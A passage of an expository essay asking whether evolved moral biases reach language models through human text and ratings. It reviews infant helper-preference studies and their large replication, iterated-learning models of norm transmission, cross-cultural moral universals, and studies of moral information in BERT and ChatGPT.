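# Do human writing and human ratings already carry evolved moral biases into AI systems?

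## The argument that human data already contain evolved moral biases

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and agents, learn mostly from human writing and partly from people's ratings of their output. Human writing is full of moral judgements, so a model trained on it learns much of what people praise and blame without explicit instruction. Some of those judgements may have evolved origins. Many psychologists and evolutionary biologists think that natural selection gave people a few moral leanings from birth, such as a dislike of those who hurt others. If they are right, training data may pass these leanings on to AI systems, and engineers who want a system to share them would not have to build them in.

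An *evaluative prior* is a learner's tendency to judge some things good or bad before it sees the relevant evidence. For example, a manager may think well of an applicant from her old university before opening the application, because of her past experience. An *evolved evaluative prior* is one that humans have because of natural selection rather than upbringing or culture. Distaste for bitterness is an example, since newborns grimace at bitter liquids long before they could learn that many poisonous plants taste bitter. An *explicit prior* is an assumption about good and bad that designers build into an AI system before it learns from data. For example, the makers of a household robot might build in the assumption that causing pain counts against any plan.

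The argument that explicit priors are unnecessary runs as follows.

1. Humans have evolved evaluative priors.
2. These priors shape what people write and how they rate what they read.
3. Training on the writing and the ratings recovers the priors.
4. What training recovers guides the system in new situations.
5. So an explicit prior adds nothing.

Step 1 is a claim about human nature, step 2 about human behaviour, and steps 3 and 4 about machines, so evidence for one step is seldom evidence for the next. The conclusion also requires that a human bias carry over more or less whole and affect what the system does, so finding a trace of the bias in a model is not enough.

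### How a language model learns from people

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text (web pages, books, computer code). The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives, whether or not the continuation is useful. All later training is called *post-training*. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. For many tasks no simple test can supply that score, so developers ask people to compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the best one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, on many of these comparisons so that it can score new responses, and they use its scores to train the first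 model.

Human judgement thus enters AI systems through text, where people make judgements for their own purposes and often in passing, and through ratings, which people are asked to give. An *inherited evaluation* is a judgement of good or bad that a model has picked up from either source without anyone giving it as a rule. Suppose a base model is continuing a story about a man who robs his blind neighbour, and it writes that the rest of the village shuns him. Nobody programmed the model to write this, and it comes from the way people tell such stories.

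### The infant evidence for inborn evaluation

Adults are poor subjects for testing step 1, because the effects of decades of upbringing are hard to separate from whatever they had at birth. Developmental psychologists have therefore turned to babies who cannot yet speak. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) reported the best-known experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*. Infants of six and ten months watched a puppet show in which a wooden character with googly eyes, the climber, tried and failed to climb a steep hill. On some trials a helper pushed the climber up the hill, and on others a hinderer pushed it down. The infants watched these events repeatedly until their attention flagged, and could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer.

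Every six-month-old reached for the helper, and so did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds, a result covered in news reports such as HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*. In further tests, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character that had neither helped nor hindered, and preferred the neutral character to the hinderer, which suggests that they were drawn to the helper and put off by the hinderer. In a passage that Goldman quotes in *origins of morality puppet show style*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom stress that the infant judges a social act as an "unaffected, unrelated" third party. They also took the results to support the view that this capacity is "universal and unlearned", and Step 1 of the argument requires that it be unlearned.

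Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, argued that unrelated individuals can gain a lot by cooperating, but only if they will make sacrifices for one another, can recognise and dislike those who won't, and are ready to punish them or support others who do. If human morality evolved to sustain cooperation, these tendencies should appear early in life, and Hamlin found signs of each. Newborns react to the distress of others. From about four and a half months, when infants can first reach for things, between 75% and 100% of them preferred the puppet that helped another in every one of her group's studies, including those with different puppets and plots, such as opening a box or getting back a dropped ball. When the researchers replaced the puppet in need with a mechanical claw, the preference vanished, although the other puppets moved exactly as before.

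The infants also seemed to care about what the characters knew. In one study of ten-month-olds, a puppet showed that it liked one of two toys. Two other puppets then each lifted a door, one giving it access to the toy it liked and the other to the toy it had avoided. Infants strongly preferred the puppet that gave access to the liked toy, but only if both door-lifters had earlier seen which toy the first puppet liked. In research on punishment, infants as young as five months favoured a character who harmed a hinderer over one who helped it. Hamlin concluded that at least some aspects of human morality are innate, meaning that they emerge without specific experiences such as being helped or harmed, seeing this happen to others, or hearing from adults which acts are wrong. She acknowledged that the research was still at an early stage.

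Something that appears early is not necessarily inborn, since a six-month-old has already had six months of feeding, comfort and occasional frustration. The usual argument for innateness is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill sets out in his lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology*. If infants acquire something without the evidence they would need to learn it from data alone, the argument goes, they must have some innate preparation for it. Butterfill points out that such arguments have a poor record even in the study of language, where he knows of one good example. In the moral case, it is hard to show that the evidence was missing. Hamlin notes that most of the infants in the punishment study were first-born and had presumably never seen anyone punished. That is a fair point about punishment but a much weaker one about helping, because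 babies are helped all day long.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the infants were evaluating anybody. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed that the infants merely liked whichever character they associated with an eye-catching event, the climber's bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) responded with new versions of the hill show that tested the bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber gazed toward its goal. She reported that the gaze drove the infants' preference.

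### The replication in 37 laboratories

Other groups had trouble reproducing the effect. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, showed animated films of the hill scene to infants of 14 to 16 months, after taking detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Half of the 32 infants reached for the helper. A sample that small provides limited evidence, so ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, tested the effect on a larger scale. Hamlin helped lead the project.

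Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, preregistered their study and ran it in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the social condition, infants watched a standardised film of a helper and a hinderer acting on a climber. In the control condition, the characters instead pushed an inanimate object, which had no goal they could help it reach, up or down. The control was needed because a baby who reaches for the helper may be responding to kindness or may simply like things that go up. A preference for the upward pusher in both films would have meant that the movement was the likely cause, while a preference in the social film alone would have pointed to helping.

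In the social condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper, and in the control condition, 55.85% chose the character who pushed up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other, so there was no preference that researchers could use the control condition to explain.

This null result is fairly informative. If roughly half of the 567 infants saw the social film, sampling error is about six percentage points either way, and the true rate for that film at those ages probably lies between 43% and 55%. The near-unanimous choices found in 2007 are far outside that range. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in the hill scene is weaker than earlier estimates, does not exist, or develops later. The last possibility matters for step 1, because a trait can be inborn and still appear late, as teeth do. The study also covers only one preference, in one scene, measured by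 a single reach. It doesn't test whether people are born averse to pain or attached to their kin. It does considerably weaken the most famous single piece of evidence for inborn moral judgement.

Michael Frank, one of the study's co-authors, warned against reading even that much into it. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), he noted that the project tested many babies but used only one set of films, which may have been poor ones, for instance too fast. He wrote that the original finding may have been a false positive, or the effect may be real and nobody knows how to produce it reliably. He presents the second possibility as little comfort, since a group of experts had tried to design a display that would produce the effect and had failed.

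Defenders of the original finding cite the wider literature. *Moral Babies?* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues from many studies that infants both expect and prefer good behaviour within their first year. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis updated in response to the failed replication, pools 181 effect sizes from 4,036 infants and estimates that 64% prefer the kinder or fairer character, with a confidence interval from 61% to 68%. It detected no publication bias, and the preference was much the same at all ages up to 32 months. If the studies are sound, the effect is real. But studies with more infants found smaller effects, as one would expect if small studies exaggerate, and 64% is still well above the range consistent with the 37 laboratories' result for their own film.

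In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used video calls to show 24 infants a scene in which a toy bear drops its ball. One rabbit rolls the ball back and another runs off with it. When the two rabbits then appeared side by side, 22 of the 24 infants looked longer at the helper. The average was about ten seconds for the helper and less than seven for the hinderer. Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a preference for the helper when the large replication did not. The ball scene seems to produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and looking time is a finer measure than a single reach. The 37 laboratories in the replication also did their testing soon after the Covid lockdowns, when babies may have been wary of unfamiliar experimenters.

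The first two reasons are plausible and testable. The lockdown explanation is weaker because it cannot account for the result of Schlingloff and colleagues, which was published at the very start of April 2020. The meta-analysis did find that live shows and films give different results, but film cannot by itself be the cause, since Woo and colleagues also used film and found the preference. Their result is limited as support for an inborn bias. Their infants were slightly older than the oldest in the large replication, so they had had slightly more time to learn, and the preference was easily disrupted. When one of the two rabbits acted out of character one time in five, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit if the lapse came last, and 35 of 69 did if it came first. When the lapse came last, average looking times still favoured the more helpful rabbit by a small margin.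 Woo and colleagues acknowledge that early social evaluation may be fragile.

Newborns would be a better test because they have had almost no time to learn. Hamlin Lab's *Publications* page lists a 2025 paper by Geraci and others reporting that newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions. But attending to an act of help doesn't show that newborns judge it good. The current evidence supports a modest preference for helpers in some scenes by the end of the first year, but doesn't establish where that preference comes from.

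### A strong version and a weak one

How much this weakens the five-step argument depends on what one takes the data to contain. On the strong version, they contain evolved evaluative priors, which are leanings that people evolved through natural selection and then expressed in text and ratings. On the weak version, the data contain adults' evaluations, whatever their origin.

If the sceptics are entirely right, no baby is born disliking people who obstruct others, and every child learns to do so from parents, playmates and stories by the age of five. The strong version would then lose its best-studied example. The weak version would be unaffected, because the adults who write novels, news reports and forum posts still dislike such people, as do the adults who rate chatbot answers. Hamlin begins her 2013 article by noting that five-year-olds asked for a story will describe virtuous princesses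 and evil stepmothers, and she asks where that moral sense comes from. The weak version requires only that the stories contain moral judgements, whatever their origin.

Step 1 then becomes the claim that adults share many evaluations, which hardly anyone disputes. Steps 2 to 4 still hold when adult evaluations replace evolved priors, and step 5 may still follow. If a system has learned from its data that cruelty is bad, and acts on it, then building in that assumption adds nothing, regardless of why people came to think so.

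The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument even somewhat supports the weak version, because it depends on how little a baby has seen. In pretraining, a language model is trained on more accounts of kindness, cheating and revenge than a person could read in many lifetimes. Infants may well need inborn leanings because they have so little evidence, but it would not follow that a language model needs them too.

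Still, the weak version loses something that the strong version has, because a prior operates before the evidence comes in, while an adult's judgement forms after upbringing and culture have shaped it. The moral core that Hamlin describes is supposed to stay largely intact throughout life and to limit how later experience can change a person's morals. A model trained on adult judgements learns the verdicts on cases people write about, and may or may not learn the leaning behind them. The difference would show at step 4, when the model faces a situation unlike anything in the data. If a few simple evolved leanings lie behind a great many human verdicts, there is some reason to hope that training will find those leanings and extend them sensibly. If the verdicts come from many separate lessons learned locally, there is less reason for that hope, and only tests of the models themselves can show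 whether they generalise as people would want.

A patchwork would also contain disagreements. Hamlin accepts that societies differ considerably over which acts are obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Under the weak version, what a model inherits on those matters depends on who did the writing and the rating. Step 5 is therefore better supported for judgements that nearly everyone shares than for others.

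Even if the infant research all holds up, the strong version of the argument also implies that models inherit people's unkind leanings along with the kinder ones. Hamlin reviews a finding that infants preferred characters who hindered a puppet unlike themselves to characters who helped it. If evolution gave people that leaning and training recovers it, a designer might want an explicit prior to work against the data, however faithfully the data reflect human nature.

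## How inborn biases shape what people write

Step 2 of the argument has to explain how inborn biases could affect what people write. Before people write anything, they spend years learning norms from others, who learned them the same way. If every child has the same slight bias, it may shift the norms a little each time they are passed on, and after many generations it may clearly affect what adults believe and write. Researchers have studied how this could happen mainly with mathematical models of language change. Some of the modellers suggest extending the models to moral norms.

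### Learning from earlier learners

*Iterated learning* is a process in which each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced. Children learn a language this way, since they hear it from people who once learned it as children. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where the process leads if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

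P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as a particular grammar, and *d* is the data the learner has seen. P(h) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the average of P(d | h) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. P(h | d) is the *posterior*, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis after seeing the data. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence someone needs before adopting a hypothesis. An evaluative prior is a prior over hypotheses about what is good or bad.

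In the model, the first learner sees some data, works out the posterior probability of each hypothesis, adopts one hypothesis and then produces new data, such as a set of sentences. The second learner sees only that new data and does the same, and so on. All the learners have the same priors. Bayes' rule doesn't specify how a learner should choose a hypothesis from the posteriors, and Griffiths and Kalish considered two ways. A *sampling* learner adopts each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior, so if a hypothesis is 70% probable, the learner adopts it 70% of the time. A *maximising* learner always adopts the most probable hypothesis.

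For sampling learners, Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain converges on the prior. If people's prior for a certain grammar is 30%, then in the long run 30% of learners will speak it, whatever the first learner spoke. The core of the proof is short. Suppose that one generation already holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data it produces will then follow P(d), and the chance that a learner in the next generation adopts *h* is

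Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the data that *h* could produce add up to 1. So once the hypotheses match the prior, they stay that way. Standard mathematics then shows that other starting points lead to the same place, provided that any hypothesis can eventually give way to any other. The reason is that the first learner's data enter the process once, while the prior acts at every handover. In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2005), Griffiths and Kalish showed that the chain converges faster when each learner's data are less informative. The amount of data changes the speed but not the destination.

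The result also holds for a very large population in which everyone learns from one randomly chosen person. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that whatever people pass on this way, including legends, religious concepts and social norms, will come to fit their biases. This would support the strong version of the argument. If moral writing came from a long line of sampling learners, the frequency of each norm would equal its prior probability, and a language model that learned the frequencies would have learned the priors too.

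Even then, the priors may not be evolved. Griffiths and Kalish stress that their term "prior" covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, including memory limits, knowledge from other areas of life and general learning habits. A culture could therefore match its members' priors perfectly without revealing much about natural selection.

### Two rival norms

The long-run outcome also depends heavily on how people learn. The following example restates Griffiths and Kalish's case of two languages in terms of norms. Suppose a community has two rival norms about lost property. Under the *return* norm, finders must give it back, and under the *keep* norm, they may keep it. Children have a slight inborn leaning towards the return norm, with a prior of 0.6 against 0.4. Each child watches one adult find something, then adopts one of the norms for life. Adults follow their own norm nine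 times in ten.

Suppose a child starts out 60% sure that the norm is to return the thing rather than keep it, and expects adults to follow the norm 90% of the time. If the child sees the adult return it, the probability of the return norm rises to (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 93%. If the child sees the adult keep it, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 14%.

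If the children are sampling learners, those who watch a returner adopt the return norm 85% of the time, and those who watch a keeper adopt it 22% of the time. The share of returners stabilizes at 60%, as the theorem requires. A community that began with only keepers would reach 59% returners in ten generations.

If the children are maximising learners, they adopt whichever norm they see in action, because the leaning is too weak to outweigh even one observation. One child in ten then adopts the opposite of the adult's norm, whichever norm the adult holds, and the community settles at 50%, with no trace of the bias. The result changes if adults are so inconsistent that what a child sees is misleading 45% of the time. A child who sees the adult keep the thing then gives the return norm a weight of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the keep norm a weight of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. Every child therefore adopts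 the return norm, whatever they see.

Rival norms also agree about many cases. Both of these norms let people keep something its owner threw away, so a child who sees an adult do this learns nothing about which norm the adult holds, and relies on the inborn leaning instead. If half the cases children see fit both norms, and adults follow their norm nine times in ten, 92% of maximising learners end up as returners.

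| How children choose | What they see | Long-run share with the return norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Misleading 10% of the time | 60% |
| Sampling | Misleading 45% of the time | 60% |
| Maximising | Misleading 10% of the time | 50% |
| Maximising | As above, but half of cases fit both norms | 92% |
| Maximising | Misleading 45% of the time | 100% |

The same inborn bias can therefore look absent, mild or universal in what a community writes. Biases of different strengths can also look the same, which is a worse problem for the strong version of the argument. When maximising learners see something misleading 10% of the time, any prior for the return norm between 50% and 90% leads to the same even split. Even a complete history of the community would not reveal the prior, because children with a prior of 55% and children with a prior of 85% would make the same choices in every generation.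 A language model could learn from the community's writing exactly how many people hold each norm, but no amount of training on those choices would reveal the strength of the bias behind them.

It is unclear whether people resemble sampling or maximising learners. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in learning experiments often match their choices to the probabilities, as sampling learners do. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people learn a made-up language that varies unpredictably, for instance by using two words for the same thing. Adults mostly reproduce the mixture, while six-year-olds tend to settle on one variant. The children look more like maximising learners, although sampling learners with a stronger bias against variation would behave similarly. These experiments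 are about grammar, and children may treat norms differently.

### Why the strength of a bias is hard to read from its effects

The 92% and 100% in the table are examples of amplification, in which a weak bias has a strong effect. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths made the general case in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007). Their conference paper of the same title worked through a case with four meanings, each of which a language can express in one of four ways. A fully regular language expresses all four in the same way, much as most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed". The learners had a weak preference for regularity, which made any fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable at the start as any fully irregular one. Few of the possible languages are fully regular, and together these had about 2% of the prior probability. When maximising learners each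 saw ten examples, the long-run share of fully regular languages rose to 58%, and with three examples it rose to 84%.

Learners who see fewer examples rely more on their own expectations, so the preference has more influence. Learners without a preference produced no tendency towards regularity. But the strength of the preference often had no effect on the outcome, which depended on the order in which the learners ranked the languages.

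This happens with people as well as in simulations. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment that taught people a small invented language in which the plural marker varied randomly between "fip" and "tay". Most of the participants reproduced the mixture fairly faithfully. But when each person learned from the previous person's output, the choice of marker grew steadily more predictable, and after five generations the most common result was a language in which each noun always took the same marker. A bias too slight to notice in most individuals had produced what looked like a rule of grammar.

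What people learn also depends on what they have to talk about. Griffiths and Kalish assumed in their proof that a language gives its learners no expectations about which events are common. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption and showed that the chain then converges on a mixture of the learners' bias and the events they encounter. They tested this by having people learn and pass on names for 36 squares that differed in size and shade. The squares fell into a small group and a large group for some participants, into a dark group and a light group for others, and varied evenly in both features for the rest. Each condition had two chains of 20 people, and every chain began with random names. The names came to distinguish small squares from large ones when the sizes formed two groups, and dark from light when the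 shades did.

There were only two chains per condition, but all of them went the predicted way. Morality offers a clear parallel. Nearly every society has possessions worth stealing and children who need care, so societies could arrive at similar norms because they face similar problems, even if inborn leanings played little part.

Most children also learn from more than one person, which can strengthen the effect of a bias. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) gave sampling learners a prior of 60% for one of two grammars. Both grammars started with equal numbers of speakers, and 5% of what learners heard was misleading. When each learner heard a single utterance, the favoured grammar settled at 60%, as the theorem requires. With two utterances from different speakers it reached 82%. With three it reached 98%, even when the prior was only 51%, so the strength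 of the bias hardly mattered. A learner who hears a mixed sample and has to choose one grammar usually picks the one in the majority, so the more common grammar tends to spread further.

With three utterances, the outcome also depended on the starting point. If fewer than about 45% of people initially spoke the favoured grammar, the other one took over, despite everyone's inborn bias against it. If moral norms spread in the same way, some may be widespread because they had an early lead. An important limitation, which Smith notes, is that these learners must settle on a single grammar and don't consider that their teachers may speak different ones. More sophisticated learners might behave more as Griffiths and Kalish predicted.

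Learning from several people can also hide a bias. Smith and colleagues found that a population's language may keep its unpredictable variation even though every learner is biased against it. Each learner makes the language more regular in a different way, and these changes cancel out when the next generation hears everyone together. A strong bias can therefore have little or no effect on the language.

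In all of these models, everyone has the same bias, which is unrealistic. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (Josserand, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues, 2021) simulated social networks in which only a minority had a bias. The minority partly adapted to the majority, but it also shifted the language of the whole community. *When extremists win* studied chains of learners with different biases. The learners with the most extreme biases often distorted the result, which could match neither any individual nor the average. A norm that is common in human writing may thus reflect some people's leanings much more than others'.

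### How a weak inborn bias could support a near-universal norm

The models so far take the inborn bias as given, so they don't show how strong natural selection would have made it if it evolved. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a model by Thompson, Kirby and Smith in which biases evolve while languages spread. The model has two types of language, and many genes of small effect determine how strongly a learner favours one or the other. Learners whose language best matches that of their contemporaries have the most offspring.

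The researchers ran the model from two starting points. In one, every learner was born able to acquire only the first type of language, and in the other, nobody had an inborn preference. Both runs began with slightly more people speaking the first type and ended with almost everyone speaking it, with only the weakest possible inborn bias towards it. Cultural transmission amplified a weak bias so much that a strong one gave no further advantage, and random mutation then weakened the strong ones. When the researchers removed culture from the model, so that genes alone determined which language people spoke, strong biases evolved.

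Kirby reports that the result held under a wide range of assumptions. Smith (2018) reviews several such models in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* and concludes more cautiously that the link between evolved biases and language depends on how far culture shields those biases from natural selection or exposes them to it.

How far this applies to morality depends on why a moral leaning was useful. In the model, people benefit only by matching those around them. That describes many conventions fairly well, such as how to divide a catch or who goes first. It fits a dislike of violent people less well, because avoiding them would protect someone even if nobody else did. Natural selection could make such a leaning strong whether or not culture amplified it.

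If a near-universal norm fits the model and rests on a tiny inborn bias, most of what keeps it in place is cultural, and text is a large part of culture. The strong version of the argument, which treats text as a second-hand copy of what is in the genes, would then leave out most of what sustains the norm. A designer who wanted an AI system to share the norm might do better to give it a large collection of human writing than a perfect description of the inborn bias, which would describe only a very slight preference.

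### What survives retelling

Experiments can show which biases people actually have when they pass on stories, while the models show what could happen. The usual method resembles the children's game of telephone. One person reads a short story and rewrites it from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and the researchers record which details survive. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compares this kind of retelling with online sharing, which requires only the decision to pass something on.

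Acerbi wrote three short stories, one each to test negative content, threats and disgust. Each also had a neutral version that differed in a single detail. In the disgust story, for example, the likely source of a disease outbreak in a hospital was contaminated faeces in the toilets, while in the neutral version it was people touching one another. In the retelling experiment, 1,080 people in Britain retold the stories in chains of three. There were 120 chains for each kind of content, and half of them began with the neutral version. More of the original details survived in the negative and threatening stories than in their neutral versions, but disgust made no reliable difference.

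In the sharing experiment, 1,200 people read the same stories. Half said whether they would share each one anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and the other half said whether they would share it with friends. Both groups were more willing to share the negative story than its neutral counterpart. The threatening detail had no reliable effect on either group. The disgusting detail made no difference to sharing with friends and slightly reduced willingness to share anonymously. Negative content therefore had an advantage in both experiments, threats had one only in the retelling experiment, and disgust had none in either.

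The samples are fairly large, but the study used only one story for each kind of content, so some of the results may be due to the particular story. Both versions of the disgust story were about catching a disease, which may have made them equally gripping. In earlier experiments by Eriksson and Coultas, which Acerbi cites, disgusting content did better when people chose what to read, retold it and chose what to pass on. Acerbi also notes that the study had no positive version of the negative story, so strong emotion of any kind might have done as well.

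The usual evolutionary explanation for a negativity bias, which Acerbi gives, is that people who noticed and remembered dangers were more likely to avoid them. The bias would lead people to write more about crimes, betrayals and disasters, and may indirectly give a language model more examples of condemnation. But paying attention to bad news is different from making a moral judgement, and the bias doesn't determine what people condemn. The experiments also tested adults, so they can't show whether the bias is inborn or acquired by growing up with newspapers and novels.

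Acerbi suggests that biases may be stronger when people have to remember and reproduce a story than when they merely forward it. Kirby describes an experiment he ran with Tamariz that supports this. People copied an abstract drawing, the next people copied their copies, and so on. The drawing stayed as complex as the original when people could look at it as they worked, but became simpler with each generation when they had to draw from memory. People retell spoken stories from memory, whereas writing can stay the same for centuries and sharing a post doesn't change its wording. Written culture may therefore move towards people's biases more slowly than oral culture does.

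### Moral writing from many societies

If inborn biases shape moral norms, the same norms should appear in many unconnected societies. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. Almost every judgement they found was favourable, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies using software that counts morally relevant words, and again found most of the seven in most societies, in every region of the world.

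This is good evidence for the weak version of the argument, that the data contain adults' shared evaluations. A system that learns from writing about almost any society will be exposed to approval of fairness and loyalty. However, visiting scholars wrote most of the accounts, and they may have been quicker to notice moral rules that resembled their own.

The findings are much weaker evidence that the seven norms are inborn. Every society has to raise children, share food and settle disputes, and people who face the same problems may work out the same solutions and teach them to their children. Curry and colleagues describe morality as a set of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Societies also inherit norms from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours, so the 256 societies are not independent tests.

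Even if an inborn bias did play a part, its strength would remain unknown. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that nearly all languages can share a grammatical property without people having a strong inborn constraint in its favour, because transmission can turn a weak bias into a rule with hardly any exceptions. Similarly, a norm that nearly all societies share may not reflect a strong inborn bias.

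Measuring a bias therefore requires tests on learners as well as on texts. Griffiths and Kalish interpret a prior as the amount of evidence someone needs, which suggests one such test. Researchers could teach young children invented norms, some kind and some unkind, and compare how many examples the children need before they adopt each one. If children needed fewer examples for the kind norms, that would show a prior and roughly how strong it is, but not where it came from.

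## What language models recover from human text

Step 3 of the argument is that a model trained on human writing learns the evaluations in it. Pretraining only rewards predicting text, so whether this is true depends on why prediction would lead a model to learn those evaluations, and on how many of them it learns.

### Why prediction rewards knowledge of human judgements

At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce its *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If word *w* follows a certain kind of passage with frequency p(w), and the model gives it probability q(w), the average loss is

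−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where the sum runs over all words. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so the model does best by matching how often writers use each word.

Suppose 80% of stories about a man who cheats a widow go on to condemn him. A model that gives condemnation a 50% chance has an average log loss of 1 bit. The loss falls to 0.72 bits if the model predicts 80%, but rises to 1.34 bits if it predicts 99%. In this case, greatly exaggerating a human leaning produces a higher loss than missing it altogether.

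The model can do better still by distinguishing between writers. If half of the stories come from sermons, which condemn the man 95% of the time, and half from comic novels, which condemn him 65% of the time, a model that can tell the two apart lowers its average loss to 0.61 bits. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for representing how particular writers judge things, even when those writers disagree, but not for adopting their judgements. Whether the model acts on any of those judgements is a separate question.

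Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use. A leaning that most writers share is therefore likely to appear in a model's output by default, whatever its origin.

### A moral direction in BERT

Researchers were looking for human judgements inside language models before chatbots became popular. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that Google had trained to fill in missing words in 3.3 billion words of English books and Wikipedia articles. With a small addition, BERT can turn any sentence into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings are close together in this space. The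 researchers wanted to know whether some direction in it leads from things people think they shouldn't do to things they think they should.

They started with 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" through "go" to "congratulate". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the points for the ten results. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of points varies most. The moral score of any new phrase is how far along that direction it lies:

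score = **u** · **m**

Here **u** is the point for the phrase and **m** is the direction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that "kill people", the most extreme phrase, received −1.

To compare the scores with human opinion, the researchers asked 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 online workers from ten countries to answer yes or no to questions such as "Should I kill time?". The scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 for the Darmstadt group and 0.79 for the online group, accounting for about 61% of the variation. "Killing time" scored 0.4 even though it contains the verb "kill". When the researchers started from randomly chosen verbs, the main direction correlated at most moderately with human opinion. BERT's representations thus contained the moral information, but the researchers needed a suitable set of verbs to find it.

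Some of the errors were large. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans" at −0.7, although most of the online workers approved of eating meat. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1. The direction may also partly measure pleasantness, since "smile" and "welcome" scored near the top and "destroy" near the bottom. This usually makes little difference, but a moral sense has to distinguish what is right from what is pleasant when, for example, a surgeon hurts a patient to help them.

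In a further test, Schramowski and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differed in a few words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The score identified the more acceptable sentence in 84% of 966 pairs, without training on that task. BERT had evidently learned much about what English-speaking writers approve of. The researchers caution that it may reflect only the views of the groups whose writing it learned from.

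### What models keep when they retell a story

A model may also inherit human biases about what is worth repeating. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave an early version of ChatGPT the stories from five earlier experiments in which people had passed them from person to person. After preregistering their predictions, they asked ChatGPT to summarise each story and make it shorter, then gave it its own summary with the same request, for three rounds in total. They ran five of these chains per experiment and recorded which details survived.

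All five predictions held. The last column of the table shows roughly how much larger a share of the favoured details survived, so 0.117 is about 12 percentage points.

| Favoured details | Compared with | Example of a favoured detail | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting gender stereotypes | Contradicting them | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | 0.058 |
| Negative | Positive | A passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | 0.117 |
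| Social | Non-social | A student has an affair with a professor | 0.321 |
| Threatening | Negative or neutral | A running shoe can cause sprained ankles | 0.523 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | Other details | The hairs on a man's chin turn into spiders | 0.076 |

In its summaries, ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. One such detail was a man taking an old woman's bag, which could have meant he was helping her or robbing her.

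Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that natural selection can't have given ChatGPT these biases. They suggest that people with such biases have spent centuries choosing which stories to preserve, and that the model learned from the result. This explanation combines steps 2 and 3 of the argument. Some of the differences between ChatGPT and people fit it well. In the original stereotype experiment, people were at first better at remembering details that broke the stereotype, and stereotypical details gained the advantage only later in the chain. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first summary onward, as one would expect if its training text had already been through many retellings.

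However, ChatGPT may have kept the sprained ankles and the affair with a professor because it was good at summarising. The shoe report was meant to help a friend who was thinking of buying the shoes, so any competent summary would mention the injuries. The affair is also more important to the plot than a missed lecture. Even if ChatGPT was biased, the bias need not have come from text, because the model had also been through post-training on human ratings.

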